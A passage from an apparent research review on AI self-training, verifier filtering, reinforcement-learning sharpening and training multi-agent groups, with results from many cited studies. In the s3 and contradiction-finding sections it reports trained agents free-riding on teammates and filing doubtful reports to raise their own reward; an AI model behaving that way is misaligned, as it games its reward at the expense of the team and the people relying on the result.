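The objection holds for facts the group cannot derive, such as prices, customers' preferences or the result of an experiment nobody has run. The second reply holds for questions whose answers follow from what the model has already learned, as in mathematics, games and much of programming. A proof checker is valuable for such questions even if the model has learned all its rules, because it reliably separates correct derivations from mistaken ones. AlphaZero likewise had an exact result for every game it played.

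Zenil and colleagues are sceptical of runaway self-improvement, but they accept that search can make already available information usable. They object to loops in which one family of models generates the proposals, sets the targets and judges the results. A rising score in such a loop may only mean that the models' outputs have become more consistent with each other.

### Training on the group's own answers

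When developers train a model on the unfiltered output of earlier models, rare patterns can disappear and errors can build up from one generation to the next. Researchers call this model collapse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, reports that models collapse when developers replace the original data with generated text, but stay stable when developers keep the original data and add the generated text to it.

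Filtering can improve accuracy as well as prevent the damage. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues (numbers that summarise what a matrix does) of small matrices. Its top answer was right about 20% of the time, but at least one of its top 50 was right 60% of the time. New models trained on as many as 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original. When a perfect checker selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled, and imperfect checkers produced smaller improvements.

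Feng and colleagues also worked out how good the checker has to be. They analysed a simple classifier with unlimited training data. If the checker accepts a fraction φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones, the new classifier becomes perfectly accurate as long as the generator's error rate is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

If the generator's error rate is above p*, the classifier learns the opposite of the truth. In other words, training succeeds only if more of the accepted answers are right than wrong. In the earlier example, φ is 0.9 and ψ is 0.2, so p* is 82%, well above the generator's error rate of 60%. With the shared blind spots, ψ rises to 0.55 and p* falls to 62%, so training only just succeeds.

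Real training has no such sharp threshold, and accepted answers that are mostly right overall can still be mostly wrong on one subject. The classifier can become perfect because scattered errors cancel out, but shared errors tend to cluster. If the airline's agents all misunderstand the date line, most of the answers they accept about it may be wrong.

A stronger model is not always a better filter. Feng and colleagues had a Llama 2 model summarise news articles and then trained new models on a selection of its summaries. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but its selections worked about as well as random ones. Llama 2's selections produced a model better than the original. Llama 2 did have outside help, because it was choosing among summaries of many more articles than it had trained on, and Feng and colleagues point out that those articles brought in new information.

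Improvement is harder to sustain over repeated rounds of training. Song and colleagues trained models on answers the models themselves had accepted, and the generation-verification gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes. Pass@n rose for small n and fell for large n, possibly because the models rejected rare correct answers.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits became clearer with a filter and degraded badly without one. For linear regression, a simpler model, they proved that early rounds of retraining with an outside verifier can reduce random error, but that further rounds eventually move the model to the verifier's own estimate of the truth. If that estimate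 is biased, the gains level off and may reverse. By analogy, fine-tuning the programmer each month on work that the airline's reviewer approves could help for a while, then teach it the reviewer's mistakes.

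## Whether self-training adds ability or only makes it more reliable

A group that trains on the answers its filter accepts may only get more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve, which would not satisfy premise 5. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility in single models. Their results matter for groups because a group's operators would use the same training methods, and because a learning group must at least beat a single model that trains on its own successes.

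### Training as sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, describe self-training as sharpening, which means moving probability towards answers that the model already rates highly. They start with the simplest case, in which there is no outside feedback and the model's rating of an answer is the logarithm of its probability:

r(y | x) = log π(y | x)

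Here π(y | x) is the probability that the base model writes answer y to prompt x. Let y*(x) be the most probable complete answer. The model may seldom write it, because an answer has many tokens and the software draws each one at random. A trained model π̂ counts as sharpened if

π̂(y*(x) | x) ≥ 1 − δ

on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, it gives the base model's favourite answer at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of prompts. One way to get there is to sample many answers to each prompt, keep the most probable one and fine-tune the model on it.

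The definition of sharpening doesn't require answers to be correct, so sharpening helps only if the model's most probable answers tend to be right. They often are. Huang, Block and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, and picking the most probable of 50 answers often beat the usual method of taking the most likely token at each step.

Sharpening also needs coverage, meaning that the base model must produce the favoured answer often enough for training to find it. The measure is

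C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y*(x) | x)

If that answer has a probability of 1 in 10 on half the prompts and 1 in 1,000 on the other half, C is (10 + 1,000)/2 = 505, so the hard prompts account for nearly all of it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples from the base model and scores the samples needs a number of samples that grows almost in proportion to C. Reinforcement learning that deliberately tries unfamiliar answers can sometimes avoid needing this many samples, but only if what it learns from one answer carries over to others.

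A similar formula describes training with a checker. Let r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and suppose that training penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with strength β. The ideal result is

π̂(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(r / β)

This multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/β). With β = 0.5, for example, a success rate of 10% becomes 45%. A rate of zero stays at zero. In this ideal case, no correct answer becomes less likely, so pass@n cannot fall. It can fall in real training, which works from a limited number of attempts.

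### Where the base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The study measured pass@n (written pass@k in the paper) with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

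The trained models won when they had one or a few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. In one training run, Yue and colleagues followed a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | One attempt | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
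| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

An example shows how the results in both columns can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other 0.1% of the time. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 10% to 45%. But with seven attempts at each problem, the base model solves more of them on average. With 256 attempts, it almost certainly solves both, while the trained model has only a 23% chance of solving the second.

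Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model ever solved. On a 30-problem mathematics competition, a base model solved 23, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained version solved 20, including only one that the base model had not. Lucky guesses explain little of the base model's lead. The researchers read its correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The curves also crossed on programming problems, which are hard to solve by guessing.

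A model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, did score higher than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that learning from a stronger model can add new ways of reasoning, whereas current reinforcement learning mostly selects among those the base model already has. This conclusion has been influential. *MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which presents a framework for training several agents together, treats the starting model's pass@n as an upper limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

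The evidence that self-training does not raise ability above the base model's is stronger than the evidence that it reduces ability. After 150 steps, pass@256 had fallen by less than a point. On an easier mathematics test, it had risen from 96.2% to 97.2% by then, but it dropped to 95.4% by step 450. Models trained with five other algorithms also ended within about two points of the base model on all three sets of problems, and none clearly exceeded it.

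### Training that reached further

The main early reply was *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. They penalised the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, and replaced the copy from time to time so that the model could keep changing. On some tasks the trained model beat the starting model at every number of attempts, and it solved some that the starting model failed on every attempt. The range of problems it could solve grew most where the starting model was weakest. On several mathematics tests, pass@n at large n stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that may have supplied some of the ability that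 the long training brought out.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) studies programming tasks on which no attempt passes all the tests, so ordinary reinforcement learning has no successes to start from. The researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but fewer than one program in 10,000 passed every test. They then went back to rewarding only complete success. After a long plateau, the model suddenly found the key strategy, and pass@n rose by nearly 100 percentage points. The partial scores were outside information about which failures were closest to success, and an airline's test suite could supply the same kind of signal.

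Other studies use artificial tasks to control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that alter strings of letters. One function might turn "kqz" into "k-q-z", and another might turn that into "-q-zk". After reinforcement learning on problems that combined functions, the model could handle new combinations, including ones longer than those it had trained on. The skill also carried over to a different task once the model knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate the same data had none of these effects.

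*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* controls the starting point more tightly. Its model first learned only to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, and then received a reward for correct final answers. After this training, it solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts helped at first, but the gains then levelled off. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses similar rewrite rules to analyse valid shortcuts that were absent from the pretraining data. Because the researchers know every rule, they can classify each rewrite as an old rule, a new shortcut or a mistake.

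The evidence from agents with tools is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an agent to answer questions in which the result of one search determines the next. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 questions and the base agent solved 77. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Fine-tuning on expert solutions to the same training problems lowered the total to 73. These results are stronger evidence that reinforcement learning works better than imitation than that it took the agent beyond its base model.

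### Why the results conflict

Training length is part of the explanation. The run by Yue and colleagues lasted 450 steps, less than a quarter as long as ProRL's. But pass@256 fell steadily during the shorter run, so more steps of the same kind would probably not have helped. ProRL also used a wider range of tasks and took measures to keep the model from settling too early on a few kinds of answer.

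The choice of tasks matters more. If a base model already solves 96% of a test within 256 attempts, training can add almost nothing to that score. Guessable answers also leave less room for improvement, because the base model can reach them by chance. Yuan and colleagues argue that self-training fails to add ability only on tasks where the base model already has a decent pass@n (the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct). The studies with more hopeful results mostly chose tasks on which the base model did badly.

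Training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, but this recovered only part of what training had lost. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, compared which questions models could solve before and after training. In the totals they examined, more questions lost a verified solution than gained one. Some trained models became less predictable from token to token, yet their final answers became more alike. Sampling tokens more randomly therefore doesn't necessarily recover the missing solutions.

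Whether self-training adds ability may also depend on whether the training tasks are within the model's reach. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) controlled all the stages of training and found real gains in pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the tasks were at the edge of the model's competence, difficult but not yet impossible. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of both sides, reports that the current consensus is much the same.

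The problems a model can learn to solve through reinforcement learning depend on the strategies it has already seen. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small Qwen model arithmetic problems in a disguised number system. Some asked for the result of a series of operations, which is easiest to find by working forwards. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number, which is easiest to find by working backwards. They fine-tuned one version of the model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a mixture. All three scored about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, the forward version levelled off at about 60% and the backward version at about 50%, while the mixed version reached at least 95%. The mixed version had learned which strategy suited which problem, but no version developed a new strategy.

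This result still leaves room for groups to improve. If members have learned different strategies, training on their combined work could supply a mixture of strategies that none of them had alone. Copies that all use the same strategy would not provide such a mixture.

### From one in 100,000 to one in two

Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2. This multiplies the odds of success by 99,999, which corresponds to a β of about 0.087 in the formula for training with a checker. The improvement is sharpening, because the base model could already produce the right answer.

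Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it could solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Under that definition, the trained model has become more efficient but has gained no new capability. In their experiment, however, the problem would have counted as newly solvable, because the base model would have a 99.94% chance of failing all 64 attempts, while the trained model would almost certainly succeed at least once.

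The practical difference is enormous:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success in one attempt | 0.001% | 50% |
| Pass@1,024 | 1% | almost 100% |
| Average attempts until the first success | 100,000 | 2 |
| Tokens until then, at 10,000 per attempt | 1 billion | 20,000 |

Someone who wants the problem solved would also need a reliable checker to find the base model's one right answer among 100,000. With the trained model, they could simply take the most common answer, as long as the wrong answers were scattered, so for them training has added a new ability.

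Still, calling it sharpening highlights how hard the change is to achieve. In reinforcement learning, a model often attempts a problem about eight times before each update. At a success rate of 1 in 100,000, only about one in 12,500 of these sets of eight attempts would include a success, so training can't easily make this jump at once and needs intermediate steps.

### How small gains can chain

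A model also succeeds 1 time in 100,000 on a job of five independent steps if it completes each step one time in ten. If training raises the success rate of each step to 87%, the model completes the whole job about half the time (0.87⁵ = 0.498). Making each step 8.7 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the whole job about 50,000 times as likely to succeed.

The steps are also far easier to train, because eight attempts at a single step include at least one success 57% of the time. Once the job works half the time, larger tasks built from it become feasible too. Three such jobs in a row would succeed about one time in eight, compared with once in 10¹⁵ attempts before training.

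As a rough condition, training can begin on a task of m pieces if

qᵐ ≥ 1/n

where q is the model's success rate on each piece and n is the number of attempts that training can afford per problem. This means at least one expected success. With eight attempts and five pieces, q must be at least 66%. The chain can continue as long as training makes each new task reliable enough to serve as a piece of the next. There must also be tasks of suitable difficulty, and a way to check success, at every level.

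The calculation assumes that a model can combine skills it has learned separately, but models often can't. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two separate mathematical skills produced strong results on each skill but rarely on problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most cases where the solution required a new strategy.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same one-way pattern in tasks such as inserting and deleting items in a list. Training on single operations did little for sequences of operations, while training on sequences improved both. They explain it with a bound:

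probability of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps

Here C measures how well the single-step training covers the situations that arise in the whole task, and for a task of T steps it is at least T. Even with ideal coverage, a 1% error rate on each step therefore guarantees only that a 20-step task fails at most 20% of the time. The guarantee is weaker if the task leads to situations that were rare in training. On a task that required merging the results of separate branches, the model trained on single steps was almost perfect on those steps, but its accuracy on the whole task soon fell to near zero.

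Training on problems that combine two steps seems to help models with problems that combine three. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving one required the answer to the other. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning builds combined reasoning only when the model already has the component skills. It also finds that imitation can generalise about as well when given a careful mixture of single and combined examples, which qualifies the contrast that Yuan and colleagues drew.

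The most direct test of chaining is *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), in which models wrote their own training answers for problems that were too hard for them. The model solves the parts of a problem, a rule joins its answers, and the model then trains to solve the whole problem directly. It can then help label larger problems. Small models trained on additions of three to seven digits extended their range towards 23 digits with this method. They made little or no progress when they labelled the harder additions by attempting them whole.

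Starting accuracy had a large effect. On mazes that grew by one room per round, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms after twelve rounds, while one that began at 79.9% averaged 19.4%. If errors are independent, a model would get thirteen rooms in a row right 92% of the time at the higher starting accuracy and 5% of the time at the lower.

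Shin and colleagues also show that training on self-made answers can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They gave a model chains of five string operations after it had learned only chains of one and two. Ordinary reinforcement learning never produced a correct chain, even with twice as many tokens. After a short round of training on answers assembled from the model's own predictions, reinforcement learning steadily improved the model. Only 77% of the assembled answers were correct, but training on them made the model succeed often enough to learn from the rewards. On short Python programs, where ordinary reinforcement learning already worked, the same preparation led to a slightly better score (55.6% against 54.3%) with half the compute.

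The chain stops when the joined answers don't contain what the model needs to learn. In one task, the model had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The rule for joining answers took the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves, so it was always wrong when a longer run crossed the middle. Accuracy on such runs fell almost to zero once they were three symbols longer than the longest run in either half, and filtering out the wrong answers didn't help. A similar gap appeared in more realistic work. A model that knew 119 text-processing commands learned to combine them into sequences with 88% accuracy when every command had appeared in combined training examples, but only 46% when none had, even though it had practised each command on its own.

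In all of these tasks, the researchers specified how to split the problem into parts and how to combine them. An airline's AI agents would have to work out for themselves that changing a booking involves a fare calculation, a date conversion and a refund, and that the refund depends on the other two.

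## Training several agents together

When the airline's operators fine-tune on a month of good work, they can either train each agent on its own work, so that the programmer and the reviewer gradually become different models, or train one model that all four agents share. With a shared model, every agent learns from the work of all four, but the agents also become more alike, and similar agents miss the same faults. The operators must also decide which work to train on. When a release fails, the failure alone doesn't show whether the fault lies in the plan, the code or the test.

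### Separate weights for each agent

Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Finetuning*, gave each agent its own weights. They copied one base model to make three generators and three critics, and trained the copies without an answer key:

1. Each generator answers a question.
2. Each critic takes over one generator's answer, reads a summary of the other answers, and writes a new answer.
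3. The most common final answer counts as correct.
4. Each generator trains on those of its own answers that match the majority.
5. Each critic trains on its own records that end in the majority answer. Some of them start from a different answer and show a correction. The rest start from the majority answer and show the agent keeping it.

Suppose the generators answer 42, 42 and 36, and all three critics then answer 42. The first two generators each gain a training example, and the third gains none. The third critic trains on the change from 36 to 42, and the other two train on examples in which the answer stayed 42.

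The generators differ at first only by chance, since nobody assigns them different subjects or methods, and training each one on its own output reinforces the differences. This is nearly the opposite of boosting, where later learners train more on what earlier ones got wrong, because each generator trains on what it already gets right. Only the critics train on corrected errors.

The table gives accuracy on competition mathematics after one round of training on 500 questions:

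| Base model | One answer, untrained | Debate, untrained | Debate, one shared model trained | Debate, separate models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 55.7% | 56.8% | 60.6% |
| Phi-3 | 45.6% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3 | 46.8% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 57.4% |

Separate training beat shared training by 2 to 5 points. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so no single comparison is strong evidence. But separate training also scored higher on school-level word problems and plain arithmetic with all four base models, so it did better in all twelve comparisons.

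The gap between the two methods widened with more rounds. Between the first and fifth rounds, the Phi-3 group's accuracy rose from 58.8% to 66.0% and the Mistral group's from 22.5% to 28.2%. With a single trained model, accuracy levelled off after the first round and then fell, while its answers grew more alike. The separately trained agents' answers stayed varied, and by one measure each critic's answers became harder for the others to predict. Later rounds still added less than the first. For Phi-3, the first round added 5.4 points to untrained debate, and the next four added an average of 1.8 points each.

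With Mistral, most of the majority answers used as training labels were probably wrong, since debate before training was right on only 18.2% of the test problems. Training still helped, perhaps because answers that several agents share supply more of the training examples and are also more often right.

These results are good evidence that separate weights preserve useful differences between copies, but weaker evidence that the group exceeded its base model with the same amount of compute. The majority-vote baseline used three answers, while the debating groups wrote at least six answers and a set of summaries. Subramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that training and running several models also takes more compute.

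### Learning from failed attempts

On hard tasks most attempts fail, so a group that trains only on its successes has few examples to learn from. *SiriuS* (Zhao, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) also repairs failed attempts. In one of its groups, a physicist agent analyses the question, a mathematician agent works out the quantities, and a summariser gives the answer. If the answer is right, the whole exchange goes into a library, and each agent later trains on its own part, without the method trying to identify which step led to the right answer.

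If the answer is wrong, an additional agent writes feedback based on the true answer. The original agent tries again, and the system rewrites the new attempt as a direct solution that doesn't mention the feedback. The group finishes the problem from there. SiriuS uses the true answers both to sort attempts and to guide repairs, whereas the generators and critics had only their own vote.

The reported gains of 2.86% to 21.88% are relative to the best competing method on each test. The scores are consistent with tests of 107 physics questions and 65 chemistry questions. If those sizes are right, the smallest gain is one extra correct answer (36 instead of 35) and the largest is seven (39 instead of 32). On 500 biomedical questions, a GPT-3.5 group scored 71.8% before training and 74.2% after it. The trained group scored 73.4% without the repairs, so they added only 0.8 percentage points.

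In another set-up, one agent answers the biomedical questions, a second judges whether each answer is right, and a third criticises the answers that the second rejects. With GPT-4o-mini, training all three raised accuracy from 58.2% to 66.8%. When Zhao and colleagues put the untrained judge back, accuracy fell to 59.4%, while restoring the untrained critic lowered it only to 64.2%. Learning which answers to leave alone therefore mattered more than learning to write better criticism. But a single untrained GPT-4o-mini had scored 67.4% on the same questions in their main experiment, so training mostly undid harm that the group's own reviewing had caused.

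*MALT* (2025), by Motwani and colleagues, also uses correct answers, but tries to give each agent credit for its own step. A generator writes several answers, a verifier writes several critiques of each answer, and a refiner writes several revisions in response to each critique. The method compares the revisions with the true answer and uses the results to score the critiques and answers that led to them. For example, a critique counts as good if two of its three revisions are right, regardless of the results for other critiques. Each model then trains on the good and bad examples of its own step. The drawback is that attempts multiply at every stage, so three versions of each step require 27 revisions per question.

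### Rewarding the whole team

The systems described so far have fixed roles and a fixed order of turns. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained agents to organise themselves. Their method, s³, runs several copies of one model at the same time, each on its own copy of the task, with no leader. An agent can message one teammate or all of them and can read its messages whenever it chooses, but it never sees the others' reasoning.

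In the first task, each of four agents receives a private number between 1 and 99, and the team must return all four in ascending order. The team succeeds if any member submits the correct list. The whole team then gets the reward

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A team that succeeds with 40% of its tokens earns 0.9. A team that fails earns nothing, however few tokens it used, so giving up early never pays.

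Eight separate teams attempt each problem, and the training algorithm compares them. Team g's advantage is

A_g = (R_g − average reward of the eight teams) / their standard deviation

Suppose two teams succeed and earn 0.9 each, while the other six earn nothing. The average is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so the successful teams have an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. The algorithm applies each team's advantage to every token its members wrote, including their messages, so an idle member of a winning team gets the same credit as the member that did the work. But over thousands of teams, behaviour that is more common in winning teams becomes more likely, while the effects of behaviour equally common in winning and losing teams largely cancel out.

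Teams built on a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 1.6% of the time before training and 93% of the time after 200 updates. Teams that trained by imitating their own successful attempts reached 35%. Teams reached 13% when each member earned a reward only for submitting the right list itself, although they could send the same messages and had as many attempts to learn from.

Individual rewards failed because an agent's number helps only its teammates. More and more agents learned to read the others' numbers before sending their own, and many stopped sending at all. Economists call this a public goods problem, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each does better by leaving it to the others. With the shared reward, about 80% of teams settled on the simplest solution, in which every agent broadcasts its number once. The airline could run into the same problem if it rewarded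 each agent only for its own finished tasks. Training would favour a tester that skips its notes, since the notes save time only for others.

The learned habit partly carried over to larger teams. With eight agents, s³ teams succeeded more than twenty times as often as teams trained by imitation, but with 16, all the methods did badly. Jha and colleagues point out that the task gets harder quickly as teams grow. If each number reaches a given agent correctly 95% of the time, that agent gets the full set 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% of the time in a team of 16.

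An agent working alone could only guess the other numbers, so every success here depends on communication. But training only taught a very small model to reliably follow a prompt that already explained what to do and gave an example of a broadcast.

### When each agent could succeed alone

The second task is a harder test of whether working as a team helps. Agents explore a branching maze of 391 rooms with 27 possible exits, only one of which is real. A single agent could find it, but a full search takes up to 780 moves, usually more than an agent can make within its token limit. The baseline is the pass@n of independent copies of a model trained alone on the same mazes, with as many attempts and the same token limit per agent.

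| Agents | s³ minus independent agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | −8.3 |
| 2 | +4.7 |
| 4 | +9.4 |
| 6 | +7.3 |
| 8 | +0.5 |
| 12 | −1.6 |
| 16 | 0.0 |

The six-agent gain of about seven points is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, but the four-agent gain is not. With eight or more agents, independent search nearly always succeeds, so there is little room for improvement.

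Exchanging a few messages helped the agents by spreading them out. Every agent sees a room's doors in the same order, and copies of the same model tend to try the first door. Without messages, teams did much worse when the exit was behind the third door than when it was behind the first. Teams that communicated did about equally well in both cases, because agents claimed different branches and reported the ones they had finished. Communication nearly halved the number of rooms that more than one agent explored.

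Four agents in the maze did as well with individual rewards (90.6% success) as with the shared reward (89.6%). An agent that reports an empty branch helps the others reach the exit, and it loses little by sharing because it benefits from their reports too.

However, most of the ability came from scripted demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues had their agents imitate programmed explorers that announced their branches and reported dead ends. Four-agent teams succeeded 2.6% of the time with the original model, 84.9% after the demonstrations and 89.6% after reinforcement learning. Teams trained by reinforcement learning alone succeeded 13.5% of the time, no better than independent agents. Reinforcement learning in the maze thus refined a way of cooperating that people had designed, while the agents in the number task found their own way to cooperate from a hint in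 the prompt.

Jha and colleagues also note that they used two tasks, small models and one training run per condition. They evaluated each trained model with six random seeds, but this doesn't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

### Rewarding each agent for what it added

A shared reward works less well when agents can add bad work to a joint result. He and colleagues trained four 4-billion-parameter agents to find contradictions planted in software documentation. The group's answer combines everything the agents report. It is scored by F1, which balances recall (the share of planted contradictions found) against precision (the share of reports that are correct).

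They compared several ways of assigning credit, including one based on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine that the members join the group one at a time. Each receives the change in the group's score when it joins, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = average over orders of [v(earlier members and i) − v(earlier members)]

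where v is the score that a set of members would get. If two agents report the same contradiction, whichever joins first gets the credit, so on average each gets half. A false report counts against the agent that made it.

He and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simpler score, in which each of four real contradictions is worth 0.25 and each false report costs 0.0625:

| Agent's reports | Own score | Team reward | Shapley credit |
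|---|---|---|---|
| Two real, one of them shared | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| One real (the shared one), one false | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.063 |
| Three false | −0.188 | 0.250 | −0.188 |

Under the team reward, the agent whose reports are all false receives as much as the others. The Shapley credits add up to the group's score of 0.25, while the agents' own scores add up to 0.5 because they count the shared finding twice.

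After 40 training steps, groups of four gave these results on new documentation:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 6.2% | 33.3% | 10.5% |
| Own success | 5.5% | 12.2% | 7.7% |
| Team reward | 8.3% | 15.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 9.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |

An agent that trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when it worked alone, but groups of such agents did worse than untrained groups. He et al. explain this by calculating that one more report raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. An agent whose F1 is 8% therefore gains on average from any report that is more than 4% likely to be right. It learns to report almost anything, and the group's list then includes the doubtful reports of all four agents.

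Shapley credit made the agents more careful, but even the best groups found fewer than one contradiction in ten. The results probably differ from those of s³ because the tasks differ. Sorting numbers needs a contribution from every agent, and the team can fail if one stays silent, so comparing whole teams gives a clear signal. In the audit, members' contributions add up, so it is hard to tell from a team's score who was careless.

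### Training agents to pass on their facts

The hidden-profile tests showed that untrained agents often pass on their conclusions and leave out the facts. He et al. tried to train agents out of this habit without using correct answers. They had a 27-billion-parameter model write new decision problems in the style of HiddenBench, and kept 697 that group members could solve only by pooling their facts. This set, SplitBench, has 501 problems for training and 196 for testing.

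The filter checks only an agent's first message, which the agent writes before reading anything from the others. A message passes if it states all of the agent's private facts and takes no position on the decision. A program can check this without knowing which option is right. The messages that pass become the training data for the first generation. To train the second generation, the researchers sampled four messages from the first generation for each agent in a group and kept the shortest that passed.

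The table shows how far each group was above or below the pass@n of independent base-model agents with the same budget, in percentage points:

| Model and debate format | Untrained | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, standard | −49.8 | −7.7 | +11.7 |
| 9B, three steps | −25.3 | −2.8 | +15.9 |
| 27B, three steps | −0.9 | +20.1 | +28.4 |

To test whether a second generation does better only because it has had more training, He and colleagues trained a control that also started from the first generation, with the same filter and number of steps, but used messages from the untrained base model. With the 9B model, the second generation finished 19.2 points above this control. In four more pairs of training runs from each of two starting points, the second generation led in all eight pairs, by an average of 11.5 points. So the first generation's better messages helped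 train the next one, though by less than the first comparison suggested.

The 27B group improved differently, by writing less. Between the first and second generations, its accuracy stayed level while its budget fell from the equivalent of 9.6 independent agents to 6.4, which moved it further above pass@n.

He and colleagues also checked whether the 9B agents had become better at making decisions by giving single agents all the facts for the original HiddenBench tasks. The untrained model was right 92.7% of the time, the first generation 92.6% and the second 90.9%. On tasks that the agents could solve alone with all the facts, the group's accuracy when the facts were split among its members rose by 17.7 points in the first generation and another 6.4 in the second. Training made the agents much better at pooling the facts they were given, but did not improve their knowledge or reasoning.

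In a longer run, researchers trained four 9B agents on three-round debates about similar generated decisions. They kept a message only if the agent's final answer matched that of at least three of four base-model copies given all the facts. The group's accuracy rose from 0.509 to 0.886 over five generations. On fresh tasks, the first generation added about 20 points and each later one added between 4 and 7. An agent with only its own facts stayed below 0.18 throughout. The group started 0.15 below the pass@n of its own members and ended 0.23 above it, while its budget fell from the equivalent of 13.9 independent agents to 7.9. The 0.886 is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same 200 tasks to choose between candidate models.

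That run had no solo-training control. A separate run had one, and its group reached 0.836 after three generations, far above agents trained on their own solo answers within the same limits. The comparison favors the group, because solo training cannot supply a fact that only another member holds.

The test also could not have detected better judgement than the base model's, because the "right" answer in both training and testing is what the base model concludes when it has all the facts. A score of 0.886 means that the group agreed with its fully informed base model on 88.6% of decisions. Training brought the group closer to the judgement the base model already had, which is valuable when the facts are scattered.

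### Whether one model can absorb what its group learned

If one model could take in everything its group had learned, the operators could replace four agents with one, or make four copies of the improved model and start again. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, tried the second plan with Qwen3.6-27B on open-ended research tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy. The same model does the work, judges it and designs the group:

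1. The model writes a plan for a main agent and several sub-agents. The plan sets out their roles, their order and what each must hand back.
2. Copies of the model carry out the plan. The model compares the result with the best so far and revises the plan.
3. For each task, the group carries out the best plan 18 times. The model ranks the results in pairs, and up to 15 of the best records become training data.
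4. The researchers remove the plan from the prompts in these records and fine-tune the model on them. It must therefore learn to organise the work without instructions.

Two cycles on eight training tasks raised the model's score per output token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6 on four public research benchmarks. The gain came from both higher scores and shorter output, in proportions that varied by benchmark. On MLR-Bench, which tests machine-learning research, the score rose from 1.58 to 2.40, so most of the gain came from higher scores. On DSBench, which tests data science, the score rose only from 0.473 to 0.482, so nearly all of the gain came from shorter output. On command-line tasks outside research, the score fell from 37.3% to 35.2%, a change within the margin of error.

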